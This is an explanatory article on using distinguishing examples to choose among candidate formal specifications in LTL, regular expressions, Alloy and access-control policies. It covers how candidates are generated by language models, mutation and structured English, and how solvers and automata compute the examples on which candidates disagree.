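# Distinguishing examples for choosing between candidate formal specifications

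## Candidate specifications and the examples that separate them

A formal specification is a formula, pattern or policy in a language with exact rules of meaning. It accepts some behaviours of a system and rejects all others. Engineers use formal specifications to verify circuits and programs, control who may read a file, validate text entered in forms, and tell robots what to do. The requirement usually starts as a sentence in ordinary language, which an expert, a repair tool or a language model then translates into a specification. Several translations of the same sentence can look equally plausible. One way to choose between them is to compute a concrete case that some accept and others reject, then ask a person whether it should be accepted.

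### Specifications in four languages

A regular expression accepts or rejects strings. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) uses one for times on the 24-hour clock: `([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]`. Square brackets list the characters allowed at one position, and the vertical bar means "or". The pattern accepts 09:30 and 23:59. It rejects 9:30, which lacks the leading zero, and 24:00.

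An access-control policy maps requests to decisions. The standard small example is a university's rules on grades. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues based it loosely on the rules at Brown University. Students may receive external grades, and faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades. Each request specifies a role, an action and a resource. A student who asks to assign an external grade gets no permission because no rule grants it.

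Alloy is a language for describing structures in a logic of relations. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) uses a model of a building in which one room is a secure lab, each person is an employee or a researcher, and each key opens one room. The constraint `all r : Room | some opens.r` requires every room to have at least one key. An instance is one particular arrangement of people, keys and rooms, which either satisfies the constraint or violates it. Alloy's analyser searches for instances up to a size the user sets.

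The fourth language needs more explanation. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces, which are sequences of system states over time. Prasad and colleagues set their LTL problems on an instrument panel with a red, a green and a blue light, where `r`, `g` and `b` mean that the respective light is on. A trace then records which lights are on at each moment, and an infinite trace consists of a beginning followed by a part that repeats for ever. Four operators connect the moments:

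- `X g` (next): green is on in the next state.
- `F b` (at some point from now on): blue is on in this state or a later one.
- `G r` (always): red is on in this state and every later one.
- `r U g` (until): green is on in this state or a later one, and red is on in every state before that.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, take X and U as basic and define F and G from them. `F b` abbreviates `true U b`, and `G r` abbreviates `not F(not r)`. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds in the first state. This convention is easy to forget and causes much trouble, because a formula with no temporal operator at the front may constrain little beyond that state.

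### How one requirement yields several candidates

A candidate is a formula proposed as the formal version of an informal requirement. For the requirement that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later, the correct formula is `G(r → F b)`. Among the answers that people with LTL training had given in earlier studies, Prasad and colleagues also found `r → F b`, which lacks only the G. It means that if red is on *in the first state*, blue is on then or later. Researchers call this mistake "implicit G", where the writer assumes that a formula applies at every moment unless otherwise stated.

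Misreading the formal language explains only some of the differences between candidate specifications. The requirement itself may be ambiguous. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a regular expression for the countries of North America, where someone has to decide whether to include the Caribbean, and skill with regular expressions doesn't settle that. Cunha and Macedo point out that different experts may also propose different designs.

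Repair tools, which edit a faulty specification until it passes a given check, can produce several candidates too. In Cunha and Macedo's building, the original policy requires every employee to own some key that does not open the secure lab. It fails to stop an employee from owning a second key that does, so the assertion that only researchers can enter the lab turns out false. Cunha and Macedo list four repairs, each of which makes the assertion true:

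1. Every employee owns a key, and none of an employee's keys opens the lab.
2. None of an employee's keys opens the lab, but an employee may own no key at all.
3. Employees own no keys.
4. Every employee owns a key to some other room, and the people with a key to the lab are exactly the researchers.

A real repair tool would probably return something like the first, since such tools favour repairs close to the faulty text. But a repair's closeness to the faulty text is weak evidence that it is what the building's manager wants.

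Language models are the newest source of candidate specifications, and a prolific one. In September 2025, Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a regular expression that checks whether a string in the form dd-mm-yyyy is a valid date. The pattern it returned allowed 01 to 12 in the first field and 01 to 31 in the second, which puts the month before the day, so it rejects 25-12-2026 and accepts 12-25-2026. The output included a warning that the pattern did not check whether a given month has a given day, but no warning about the order. A follow-up request for the missing check produced a pattern several lines long, which few developers could inspect with confidence. Stronger models will make fewer such mistakes, but a request for just "dates" would still leave the order of day and month unspecified.

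The choice of candidate matters because every later check depends on it. Suppose an engineer uses a model checker, a program that decides whether all traces of a system satisfy a formula, to check the panel's controller against `r → F b`. A controller that starts with all lights off, switches red on a moment later and never switches blue on will pass. The proof is sound but gives false assurance, because the formula does not express the intended property, which is what the person who stated the requirement wants. The problem is starker in the building example, where Alloy's check of the lab's security succeeds under all four repairs, including the one that takes every key from every employee.

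The risk grows when a tool builds the system directly from the specification. Prasad and colleagues observe that this "correct-by-construction" approach is equally "incorrect-by-construction". Verification compares a system with a separately written property, so a mismatch may expose a mistake in either. Synthesis starts from the specification alone, so it has no such check.

### Distinguishing examples

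Two candidates can differ in their text and still give the same verdict on everything, or look nearly identical and disagree widely. Comparing them by their behaviour avoids both traps. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, set syntax aside and identify a candidate with the set of examples that it accepts. For candidates A and B, the cases of disagreement then form the symmetric difference of the two sets:

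(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A distinguishing example for two candidates is a string, request, instance or trace that one accepts and the other rejects. These examples make up the symmetric difference of the sets the two candidates accept. If that difference is empty, the candidates are equivalent and no question to a person could separate them. In that case, the learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) discards one of the candidates without asking anything.

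The light panel shows how the two halves of the formula behave. Prasad and colleagues' problem adds a third candidate to the two above, `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`, where ∨ means "or". This candidate requires that whenever red is on in the next state, blue is on now, in the next state or later. It therefore ignores a red light in the first state, and it counts a blue light that came on just before the red one. Two short traces separate all three candidates.

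| Candidate | All dark, then red, then dark for ever | Red, then dark for ever |
|---|---|---|
| A: `G(r → F b)` | reject | reject |
| B: `r → F b` | accept | reject |
| C: `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))` | reject | accept |

The first trace satisfies B but not C, and the second satisfies C but not B. B and C both accept every trace that A accepts, so any example that distinguishes A from either of them is one that A rejects. Someone who has A in mind can therefore reach it only by rejecting examples. A rejects both of these traces because the blue light never comes on.

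Such examples let a user choose between candidates in a short loop. In a complete run described by Gavran and colleagues, the user labels two examples and reads no formula. The user tells a simulated robot to take one red item from the square (7,4) and demonstrates the task once. From the sentence and the demonstration, their tool, LtlTalk, generates four candidates: (1) pick one red item there; (2) pick one item of any colour; (3) pick every red item; (4) pick every red item, but only after crossing a wet tile. The tool then shows the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. Next, the tool shows the robot reaching the square without touching a wet tile and taking only one of two red items. The user accepts this, which eliminates the third and fourth candidates and leaves the first.

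### Where the idea came from

An early example of comparing specifications by their concrete disagreements is change-impact analysis in access control. Fisler and colleagues start from a familiar emergency in which a company finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator hurriedly changes the policy and the information disappears, but the administrator still needs to know what else changed. Few organisations have a full list of formal properties against which to test the new policy, but they do have the old policy and can check the two versions against each other.

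Their tool, Margrave, translates both versions into decision diagrams, which compactly represent the policy's result for every combination of role, action and resource. It then merges the two diagrams into one that shows the old and new results for each request. In the university example, a careless edit introduces teaching assistants by giving them all the rights of faculty. Margrave's comparison lists eight kinds of request that the edit newly allows. Assistants can now assign or view both internal and external grades, whether or not they also hold the student role. Four of the eight involve external grades, which assistants should not be able to access. The comparison exposes this error without anyone having to state a property in advance. Comparing the original policy with the corrected edit shows changes only in assistants' access to internal grades.

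Margrave took 2 milliseconds to compute the difference between two versions of a conference-management policy in actual use, which needed 50 yes-or-no variables. But its raw output was rows of zeros and ones, and the administrator had to notice which rows looked wrong. The method also compared only one pair of versions at a time. Prasad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Margrave, know of no formal user study of any tool in this line of work.

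The iterative method for separating candidates comes from program synthesis. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) assembled small loop-free programs from given components. One application was working out what deliberately obscured malware computes, where a complete specification may not exist. The usual method at the time, counterexample-guided synthesis, tests each proposed program against a specification, so it needs one from the start. In Jha and Seshia's description of the 2010 method, the learner takes a program that fits all the examples so far and uses a solver to look for a second program that also fits them, along with an input on which the two differ. An oracle, which is any source of right answers, supplies the correct behaviour on that input, and the search resumes. The program needs to be checked against a specification only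 when it is the only one left.

In *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers*, Attie, Zaraket and colleagues (2013) replace the oracle with a person and search for the specification itself. They model the user's intention as a division of all possible behaviours into those the formula should accept and those it should reject. A solver generates sample behaviours, the user classifies them, and an algorithm builds the formula from the answers. The user must still supply some formal material, including a statement of which behaviours count as the same for the problem. LtlTalk (2020) reduced this input to one sentence and one demonstration.

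The recent tools differ mainly in where their candidates come from and when the person answers. Cunha and Macedo take any set of candidates, including those generated by a language model, and produce all the test cases at once so that a subject expert can classify them offline. For the four repairs of the building, two instances are enough. Prasad and colleagues' tool, PICK, gets several candidates from a language model, then has the user judge examples in rounds. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* enumerates formulas from a grammar and lets the user both label traces and answer questions in natural language.

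This approach depends on a solver finding examples on which the candidates disagree, soon enough to be useful and small enough to read. It also depends on the people who judge the examples ending up with the candidate that matches the intended property. Theoretical work largely assumes that their judgements are correct. Jha and Seshia stipulate an oracle that answers every query correctly, and Attie and colleagues stipulate a developer who classifies behaviours reliably. In practice, a person may misread a trace, or may never have considered the case before seeing the example. And if none of the candidates expresses the intended property, even correct answers can fail to rule out a wrong candidate when the examples happen not to cover the point it gets wrong.

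## Assembling the candidates

Labels on examples can only eliminate candidates, so the candidates must include the right specification from the start. They also need to vary, because an example can distinguish two candidates only if they disagree on it. Most tools now get their candidates from language models. Others edit an existing specification, or first translate the requirement into a restricted form of English with precisely defined meaning.

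### Sampling language models

The simplest method is to give one model the same request several times. Its output is partly random, so the answers can differ. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool of this kind for LTL. It shows the translation with the most votes across several runs (three in the experiments), uses the votes as a confidence score and offers the alternatives in a menu. Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translated 44.4% of them correctly before any human correction. The votes measure only consistency, so a wrong translation gets the highest confidence score if all three runs produce it.

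Resampling helps less as models improve. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), models turned English sentences about Java methods into assertions, which are conditions that a program can check while it runs. Each model made five attempts at each of 96 tasks. The open model GPT-oss got 22 tasks wrong at the first attempt, but its later attempts included a correct answer for 16 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9 wrong at first, and its later attempts included a correct answer for 2 of them. GPT-oss therefore had at least one correct candidate for 90 tasks, compared with 89 for Claude Opus 4.8.

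A prompt can also include a request for variety. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use this method when they need a large set of candidates. Their tool, ARTEMIS, lists all the model's earlier translations in the prompt and requests the 50 most likely translations that differ from them.

A second model is another source of variety. In Cosler and colleagues' test, Codex solved 11 sentences that the open model Bloom could not. That is a good reason to choose Codex over Bloom, but pooling the two helps only if Bloom also solves some sentences that Codex cannot.

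The evidence is better for combining a language model with a symbolic method. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) concerns policy mining, which reconstructs access-control rules from records of access decisions. Adding a language model's proposals to those of a symbolic method beat the symbolic method alone on seven of ten runs and tied it on the other three. The model seems to help mainly by using the meanings of names. When the experimenters replaced the names and values with codes such as A1 and v001, the model's score for recovering rules in one run fell from 1.0 to 0.33, below the symbolic method's 0.78.

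### Editing an existing specification

Syntactic mutation makes small changes to the text of a specification, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, replacing "and" with "or", or deleting a condition. It takes almost no effort and produces near misses, which differ from the original on boundary cases that the requirement's author may never have considered.

*SpecGen* (2024) randomly mutates model-written specifications of Java programs and uses a verifier to select among the results. Fifteen doctoral students rated its specifications 4.54 on average, close to the 4.83 they gave the reference specifications. But a verifier is a poor filter here because it keeps only the versions that the program satisfies. If the program has a bug, the verifier rejects the version that would reveal it.

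Most random edits also yield formulas that nobody would mean. Mutation based on documented misconceptions allows only edits that correspond to mistakes people make. For LTL, one such edit is to add or remove a G at the front, based on the "implicit G" mistake. Adding a G to `r → F b` gives `G(r → F b)`, the correct formula for the light panel.

Models seem to make similar mistakes. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested seven models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly on 306 sentences from an earlier study of how people misunderstand LTL. The models mainly misplaced or wrongly nested the temporal operators, and sometimes wrote F for G or the reverse. The same list of edits might repair a model's formula, but it would not help with misunderstandings about the subject matter, such as whether North America includes the Caribbean.

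### Translating through structured English

ARTEMIS restricts the model to writing FRETish, the structured English of NASA's requirements tool FRET, instead of LTL. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields: the scope (when the requirement applies), the condition that triggers it, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. The fields offer a fixed choice of templates, and an algorithm converts each complete requirement into one LTL formula, so the model doesn't have to place the temporal operators. Mendoza and colleagues reason that models handle English better than temporal logic.

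One of their requirements, from Lockheed Martin, tells an autopilot to pull up when a sensor exceeds its limits. A candidate translation reads:

`while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup`

The exclamation mark means "not". To arrive at this, the model splits the sentence into three parts and proposes templates for each: one for the scope, two for the trigger and nine for the response. The trigger `upon limit` reacts when the limit signal first becomes true, and `whenever limit` reacts every time it is true. The responses include "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". These twelve templates combine into up to 18 candidates. The user confirms that the parts cover the whole sentence and that each fits some field, which requires careful reading but no knowledge of LTL.

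Mendoza and colleagues tested this on 218 real requirements for systems such as a medical ventilator and robots in the nuclear industry. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a specification that experts found plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best rival method with gemini-2.5-flash, and 1.43 times as often with gpt-4.1. It also beat a rival method that used the LTL templates behind the structured English but not the grammar, so the English form itself appears to help.

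The test favours ARTEMIS because every requirement had a plausible specification in the structured language, which ARTEMIS shared with the reference specifications. ARTEMIS cannot handle a requirement that fits none of its templates, although Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed set of patterns covered over 90% of requirements.

### Merging equivalent candidates

Large sets contain many formulas with the same meaning. A tool can merge two LTL formulas once a solver has shown that no trace separates them. Without merging, the number of candidates an example eliminates is a poor measure of how many meanings it rules out. If six of ten candidates are equivalent, an example that splits the set six to four may eliminate only one meaning. Random testing is a weaker basis for merging than a solver, because the tests may miss an input on which two assertions differ.

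The different wordings are still worth keeping. For the sentence "No more than one thread can have the lock", Danso and colleagues expected `¬(x1 ∧ x2)`, but a model listed every permitted combination instead. Anyone maintaining the specification will prefer the short version.

The wording of a specification can also determine whether a proof succeeds. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem that defines the size of a growing diamond recursively. GPT-5.5 wrote one specification that repeats this definition and another that uses the closed formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Both give the same number for every n from 1 to 100, but the verifier could prove the program correct only against the closed formula. It therefore makes sense to ask the user about one specification for each meaning and choose the wording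 afterwards.

### How many candidates are needed

Some requirements need a very large number of candidates. Mendoza and colleagues had ARTEMIS generate candidates with gemini-2.5-flash until one was plausible, up to a limit of 1,000. It produced no plausible candidate for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%). Among the successes, the 99th percentile was 854 candidates, or 690 without duplicates. Many requirements need far fewer. In the accuracy test, ten candidates from the same model were enough for 61.39% of the 101 requirements that one rival method could not express.

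The standard for success was also lenient, because any plausible specification counted. Experts listed as many as 64 of them for a single ventilator requirement. A user usually has only one in mind, and generating that one may take more candidates.

Gemini-2.5-flash is now an old model, and results for newer ones depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 was right at the first attempt on 88.5% of Liu and colleagues' 96 Java tasks. The input sentences were easy, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them by describing the correct formal assertions.

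*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 164 short programming problems in the proof language Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 28.05%, GPT-5 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.63%. A specification counted only if a model wrote machine-checked proofs that it accepts every correct test case. Specifications by human experts passed this stage only 30.49% of the time when the same model wrote the proofs, so the low scores reflect weak proving at least as much as bad specifications.

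Wang and colleagues gave models a requirement together with a faulty program, without mentioning the fault. A specification faithful to the requirement should make verification fail, exposing the bug. GPT-5.5 wrote a faithful specification for 26.02% of the 903 faulty programs, GPT-5.4-mini for 24.58% and DeepSeek-v4-pro for 24.25%. All three ran with their thinking mode off, and the automatic check could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so its true rate may be higher. Even so, these results are far worse than the Java ones. Models do well when given a short, clear sentence about working code, but much worse when the code contradicts the requirement.

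### From one sentence to two finalists

Liu and colleagues' pipeline, Monty, reduces a handful of candidates to two and then asks a single question. Their example is the Java method that inserts an element into a list at a given position. A model writes five candidate formalisations of a sentence stating that, if the index is valid, the value at that index after insertion is the inserted element. One does not compile because of a stray parenthesis. Another requires the index to be less than the size of the list, which wrongly rules out insertion at the end. A third compares elements in a way that causes an error when the element is null, Java's marker for "no object".

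Monty scores each candidate in two ways. First, a test generator runs the method on many inputs and records whether the assertion holds for all of them. Second, a language model describes the assertion in English, and a further prompt compares this description with the original sentence clause by clause, checking for anything missing or extra. This comparison gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight such scores and drops candidates whose average is below 0.6.

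Monty then keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the best-scoring one that failed them. It keeps a failing candidate because nobody yet knows whether the program is correct. A programmer documenting working code wants an assertion that holds, while one looking for bugs may need the one that fails. Liu and colleagues expect the two finalists to span the ambiguity in the sentence. This is doubtful because two readings can both pass every test and still differ, and Monty does not ask about such a pair.

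The test generator looks for an input on which the finalists give different results and runs the method on it, so that the example is one the program can produce. In the list example, it inserts null. The user judges whether the intended assertion holds in that case, and Monty returns the finalist that matches the user's answer. In the experiments, an automatic oracle replaced the user and answered by evaluating the known correct assertion.

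The full test had 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, GPT-oss was right at the first attempt in 85.3% of cases and Monty in 89.7%. The assertions Monty returned were right 92.8% of the time. Stronger models had less room for improvement. With Claude Opus 4.8, correct results on the 96 tasks rose from 87 to 88 and wrong ones fell from 9 to 7.

The scores accounted for most of the selection, and the question contributed little. With GPT-oss, only 15 of the 541 tasks called for a question and had a correct assertion among the finalists. Monty chose correctly in 13 of them. A truthful answer about a genuine distinguishing example can't eliminate the correct finalist, so the two misses presumably arose when Monty searched for the example or evaluated it. The experiment leaves open how well a person would have answered.

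### When the right candidate is missing

Liu and colleagues also tried 66 sentences that describe deliberately wrong assertions. GPT-oss wrote a correct formalisation for 46 of them, yet Monty returned an answer for 62, so at least 16 of those answers were wrong whatever the oracle replied. Liu and colleagues suspect that models favour assertions that look valid, a bias that is most harmful when someone is searching for bugs.

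In the light panel example, suppose the intended property is `G(r → F b)`, but the set contains only the other two candidates, `r → F b` and `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`. The tool shows the trace that starts dark, turns red for a moment and then stays dark. The user correctly rejects it, which eliminates `r → F b`. One candidate remains, so the tool stops and returns a wrong formula. If the tool had also shown the trace that starts red and then stays dark, the user would have rejected that too, leaving no candidates. That outcome is better because the user would then know that the tool needs new candidates.

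This problem could not arise in ARTEMIS's own trials, because Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' specifications to every set before testing how many traces a user would have to inspect.

### When every candidate shares a mistake

Questions come from disagreements between candidates, so a mistake that all the candidates share never leads to a question. Suppose the date format is again dd-mm-yyyy, but both candidates put the month first. Candidate P allows days 01 to 31 in every month, while candidate Q allows only the days that each month has.

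| String | P | Q | Intended property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02-30-2026 | accept | reject | reject |
| 25-12-2026 | reject | reject | accept |
| 12-25-2026 | accept | accept | reject |

Only the first string distinguishes P from Q. The user rejects it because there is no thirtieth month, while Q rejects it because February has no thirtieth day. The user's answer is correct, but it eliminates P and leaves Q, which rejects Christmas Day in the format the user wanted. Other questions would not help, because P and Q disagree only on strings whose second field is 29 or more, and the user would reject all of those for the same reason.

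Wang and colleagues' results show that such shared mistakes can arise when models copy faults from the code they are given. Across the three models, a specification let a faulty program pass because it copied the fault in 111 cases, and because it was too weak to catch the fault in 74. For GPT-5.5, the counts were 27 and 6. These counts don't measure how often two models copy the same fault, but all three models were given the same faulty code, as every sample from a single model would be.

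Telling the model to work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before looking at the code barely helped. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Further rounds of repair raised the number to 799, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them than without.

Information from outside the candidates is a more promising remedy. A mutation that swaps the first two fields would add a day-first pattern to the set. An example that the user supplies at the start can also help, as the demonstration does in LtlTalk. If the user types 25-12-2026 as a typical valid date, that rules out both P and Q, whereas 12-12-2026 would satisfy both.

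## Computing an example on which two candidates disagree

A tool can search for an example that satisfies "A and not B" or "B and not A" in any language where it can negate a specification and combine two specifications. Prasad and colleagues require every language that PICK handles to support both operations and to have a procedure for deciding whether two specifications are equivalent. Regular expressions, LTL and access-control policies meet these conditions, but the search works differently for each.

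### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver looks for true and false values of variables that make a formula true. Cunha and Macedo illustrate their method with candidates that have just two variables, among them `a or b` and `a`. The query `(a or b) and not a` requires `a` to be false, so `b` must be true, and this assignment is the distinguishing example. The opposite query, `a and not (a or b)`, would require `a` to be both true and false, so the solver reports that no assignment exists.

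An SMT solver extends this to numbers, sequences and other data. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses the SMT solver Z3 to compare specifications of network packets. The specifications are written in 3D, a language for describing which byte sequences a program should accept as well formed. One small example is a two-byte message whose first byte must be greater than 42. The tool translates this into functions that record the position in the input, the number of bytes left and whether reading has failed.

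Suppose another candidate also allows 42 itself. The query then describes an input that this candidate accepts and the original rejects. Z3 must set the first byte to 42 and can add any second byte. The query does not fix the packet's length, so the search covers packets of every size.

### Automata for regular expressions

One of Prasad and colleagues' problems is to write a pattern for words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. The correct pattern is `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, where the plus sign means "one or more times" and the question mark makes the last letter optional. A plausible mistake is `((a|b)b)+`, which lacks the optional letter and so accepts only words of even length.

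A tool can turn each pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last character. To compare two patterns, the tool builds their product, an automaton whose states are pairs of states, one from each pattern's automaton. It then searches from the starting pair, trying short strings before long ones.

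| Read so far | `((a\|b)b)+(a\|b)?` | `((a\|b)b)+` |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| ab | accept | accept |
| aba | accept | reject |

The search finds its distinguishing example, `aba`, after three letters. The product has only one other reachable pair, for strings such as `aa` that neither pattern can accept however they continue. None of the five pairs has the mistaken pattern accepting and the correct one rejecting. This proves that the correct pattern accepts every string the mistaken one accepts, whatever its length.

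An exhaustive search also catches very small differences. Prasad and colleagues mention `a*` (any number of a's) and `a+` (at least one), which disagree only on the empty string.

### Repeating traces for LTL

An infinite trace has no last state, so the automaton for an LTL formula needs another rule for acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Because the automaton has finitely many states, a search needs to find only a path to an accepting state and a loop back to that state. The resulting trace follows the path once and then repeats the loop forever.

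The light panel's formulas `G(r → F b)` (A) and `r → F b` (B) show the whole procedure. A fails if, at some point, red is on and blue stays off from then on. The query "B and not A" is therefore:

`(r → F b) ∧ F(r ∧ G ¬b)`

An automaton with four states accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

| State | Situation | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | red on and blue off: go to 1; anything else: go to 2 |
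| 1 | B still requires a blue light | blue off: stay; blue on: go to 2 |
| 2 | B is satisfied | anything: stay; red on and blue off: may go to 3 instead |
| 3 (accepting) | red has come on, with blue off since | blue off: stay; blue on: no move, so the run fails |

If nothing is lit at the start, the automaton goes to state 2. A red light can then take it to state 3, where it stays if red remains on forever. The tool returns the trace "nothing lit, then red forever". This trace satisfies B because red is off in the first step, but violates A because red is on in the second step and blue never follows.

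No shorter trace distinguishes the two formulas. A panel that never changes violates both if it shows red without blue, and satisfies both otherwise.

The opposite query, "A and not B", requires red to be on in the first state and blue to stay off forever. But if red is on in the first state, A requires blue to come on then or later, which is a contradiction. The automaton for this query can still have a loop in which A's requirement for blue is never met, but the loop contains no accepting state. Searching the whole finite automaton proves that no trace satisfies A and violates B.

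Gavran and colleagues name repeated SAT solving as an alternative. The tool fixes the number of states in the trace, gives each light in each state its own variable and specifies where the trace loops back. With one repeating state, violating A requires red on and blue off, while B requires red off or blue on, so there is no solution. With two states, the second repeating, B becomes:

`¬r0 ∨ b0 ∨ b1`

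`r0` and `b0` stand for the red and blue lights in the first state, and `r1` and `b1` for those in the second. To violate A as well, the solver must make `r1` true and `b1` false. The first state can then be dark, show only blue, or show both red and blue. LtlTalk, which applies a similar method to finite traces, adds preferences to its queries for the shortest trace and for a starting state with as few true facts as possible. On the light panel, these preferences would select the dark first state.

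ARTEMIS searches with two open-source model checkers. It tries Spot first and switches to nuXmv if Spot has no answer after one second, as Mendoza and colleagues explain.

### Instances and requests of limited size

Alloy's logic is undecidable over structures of unlimited size, so the user has to set a scope, the largest number of objects of each basic kind. In Cunha and Macedo's building, a scope of 3 allows up to three people, three keys and three rooms. There are then nine possible pairs of a person and a key, and a Boolean variable for each pair can record whether the person owns the key. A SAT solver can then search for values of such variables that make the two candidates disagree.

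Two of the repairs to the building specification keep employees' keys from opening the lab, but only one also requires every employee to own a key. An instance with one employee, one room and one key is enough to distinguish them. The room is the lab, and the key opens it but belongs to nobody. Because the employee has no key, the instance satisfies only the repair without the ownership requirement.

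If an access-control policy has a fixed list of roles, actions and resources, only finitely many requests are possible. In the university example, a person could hold any of the eight combinations of three roles (student, faculty and teaching assistant), and there are three actions and two kinds of grade. This gives 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 requests, few enough to try them all.

The 50 yes-or-no variables of Margrave's conference policy have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, but decision diagrams allow an exact comparison without listing them. A rule such as "nobody may review a paper by a colleague" is harder because it depends on relationships among any number of people and papers. A tool that translates such rules for a SAT solver has to limit how many people and papers it considers, as Alloy does.

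### When the difference runs one way

For the light panel, the query "B and not A" has a solution and "A and not B" has none. From these results, a tool can conclude that A implies B, so B accepts and A rejects every example that separates them.

In many pairs, each candidate accepts strings that the other rejects. In Prasad and colleagues' study, one candidate for 24-hour times is `([0-9]|1[0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]`, which leaves out the leading zero. It accepts 9:30 and rejects 09:30, while the correct pattern does the opposite.

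LtlTalk joins its two queries with "or", so one call to the solver is enough to find an example. Finding out whether examples exist in both directions takes two separate queries. ARTEMIS works out which candidates imply others before it looks for examples, so it can skip combinations that no trace satisfies. When PICK finds that one candidate is strictly narrower than the other, it can show one example that both accept and one that only the wider candidate accepts.

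Fakhoury and colleagues suggest using the direction to save the user's time. For two of their protocols, one candidate was strictly narrower than another and correct, so a user could choose always to keep the narrower one. The same rule selects `G(r → F b)` on the light panel. In the building, however, it would select the repair that takes every key from every employee over the one that only keeps employees' keys from opening the lab, so it is a poor substitute for asking the user.

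### When the search finds nothing

If a tool finds no example, the two candidates may be equivalent, or the search may have been too limited. An exhaustive search of a product automaton that finds no example proves the candidates equivalent. So does an "unsatisfiable" result from Z3 for both directions of a 3D query, since the query doesn't limit packet size. In either case, the tool can safely merge the candidates.

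If a search with a size limit finds no distinguishing example, the candidates may still differ on larger ones. Suppose one Alloy candidate lets an employee own at most three keys and another sets no maximum. They are equivalent with a scope of 3, but a scope of 4 allows an employee with four keys, which only the second candidate accepts. If any two candidates are equivalent within the scope, Cunha and Macedo's prototype displays a warning and generates no test cases.

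For their experiments, they built 196 problems from students' answers to Alloy exercises, with between 4 and 28 candidates each. The faster of their two algorithms produced test cases for all of them at scope 3, so three objects of each kind must have been enough to separate every pair. The candidates were easier to separate, though, because each represented a group of answers with the same meaning. If that grouping also relied on a small scope, it would already have merged any answers that only a larger scope could distinguish.

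Limits on the length of traces have the same effect. Mendoza and colleagues limit traces to 20 states, including the beginning and the repeating part. Two candidates in ARTEMIS's structured English might require a response within 25 ticks and within 30 ticks, respectively. A trace that separates them has to delay the response by at least 26 ticks, but in a repeating trace with 20 states, any response that is still to come arrives within 20 ticks. The search therefore finds no separating trace, even though the two requirements differ.

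Mendoza and colleagues consider such cases rare, noting that the average trace in their experiments had fewer than four states. That average covers only the traces the tools found, so it can't show how many they missed. The longest trace from LtlTalk's method had exactly 20 states, which suggests the limit may have mattered at least occasionally.

The solver may also run out of time. Z3 then returns "unknown", which Fakhoury and colleagues say happens rarely with 3D specifications. A timeout is no reason to merge two candidates. A tool that merges them anyway may discard the right specification without showing the user an example.

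### Excluding impossible examples

A solver can return any example that satisfies the query, including one that could never occur. LtlTalk's candidates specify which items the robot should pick up, but don't mention walls. A solver given only the candidates could return a trace in which the robot walks through a wall and then picks up the right item. A user who rejects the trace because of the wall may eliminate the correct candidate, which requires only that the robot pick up that item.

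Gavran and colleagues prevent this by adding a description of the world to the query:

((A and not B) or (B and not A)) and W

W contains the rules of the robot's world. Every tile is exactly one of wall, wet or dry, and the robot never stands on a wall. It performs one action at a time, and each move takes it to a neighbouring tile. With W included, any solution is a trace that the simulated robot could produce. The "facts" in an Alloy model, such as the building's rule that every room must have a key, serve the same purpose.

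Such assumptions can also make two different formulas equivalent in practice. Suppose the panel's red light is a start-up warning that can be on only in the first state. Adding the assumption `X G ¬r` (red is off from the next state on) rules out every trace on which `G(r → F b)` and `r → F b` disagree. Either formula then works for that panel, so the user doesn't need to choose between them. The version with G is still safer in case someone later rewires the light.

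A false assumption hides real differences between candidates. Fakhoury and colleagues work on programs that read packets from the internet, where an attacker can send any bytes. If the query assumed that senders follow the standard, it would exclude the malformed packets that these programs have to reject.

### Testing when exact comparison is impossible

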